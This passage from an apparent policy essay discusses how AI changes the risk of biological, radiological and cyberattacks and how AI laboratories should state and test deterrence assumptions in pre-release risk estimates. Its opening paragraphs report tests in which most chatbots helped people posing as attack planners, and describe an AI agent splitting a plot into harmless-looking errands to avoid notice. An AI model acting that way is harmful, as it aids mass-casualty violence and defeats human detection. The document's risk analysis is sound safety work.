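AI also removes less of the work in a biological or radiological attack than in a cyberattack. Murphy and Stone point out that a cyberattack needs only a laptop, but making a biological weapon needs access to a laboratory and a radiological one needs radioactive material. Purchases, deliveries and helpers all give someone a chance to notice the plot. Krook warns that an AI agent could divide a plot into harmless-looking errands, so that no single helper sees the whole. Suppliers could still compare unusual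 orders, much as banks compare suspicious payments. Restrictions on dangerous materials and on detailed technical help matter more for these weapons than for hacking.

Restrictions on technical help are uneven, though. Krook cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots tested helped in more than half of their responses.

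Fear can still deter some mass-casualty attacks. A government, an organisation with leaders to protect, and a supplier who wants to spend the money all have something to lose. An accomplice who doesn't share a suicidal attacker's wish to die may also inform on him. So the lesson from cybercrime applies better to the people around a suicidal attacker than to the attacker himself, and it applies to a state weapons programme only as well as it applies to state hacking.

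### Deterrence in a laboratory's risk assessment

Before releasing a model, a laboratory estimates how much harm people could do with it. If skilled attackers lack time, a model that gives them no new ability can still multiply their attacks, as AI appears to have done for the Seoul group, whose rate of break-ins rose about 18-fold. The common argument that a model adds little risk when skilled attackers can already do what it does therefore depends on why those attackers aren't already doing more.

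Suppose 50 capable gangs each carry out ten attacks a year, and 1% of the victims are hospitals or other critical services. That makes five such attacks a year. Now suppose a new model raises every gang's attack rate 18-fold. If the gangs remain equally choosy about victims, there are 90 attacks on critical services a year. If they hold the number of these attacks constant to limit attention, there are still five. If automation makes them less afraid and the share rises to 3%, there are 270. The gangs are equally skilled in all three cases, but the estimate varies by a factor of 54.

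A laboratory should therefore write down its assumption about deterrence, specifying which attackers it covers, which victims they are supposed to avoid, and whether they hold back for fear of arrest, of losing a safe haven, or of something else. The assumption should be specific enough to test. For example, "Established ransomware gangs will not increase the share of their attacks that hit hospitals" can be checked against each gang's claimed victims, while "Criminals avoid attention" is too vague.

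The laboratory should then repeat the estimate with deterrence set to zero. If the decision to release stays the same, the assumption about deterrence doesn't matter much. If the decision changes, it depends on attackers being deterred, and the laboratory needs evidence of that from the period when agents were already doing the work. Forum posts from 2025 would not be enough. For attackers who don't expect to survive, the laboratory should start by assuming no deterrence.

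After release, the laboratory can check its assumption against its own records. It can see whether users it has warned come back, whether skilled users start choosing more conspicuous victims, and how many of its referrals lead to an arrest. It should decide in advance which results would make it tighten access, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain them away. A fall in detected misuse would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that attackers were frightened off or that they moved to their own machines.

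People outside the AI companies don't have the figures to check any of this. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. A count of referrals by type of crime, with the number that led to police action, would let outside researchers estimate p for people who misuse a hosted model.
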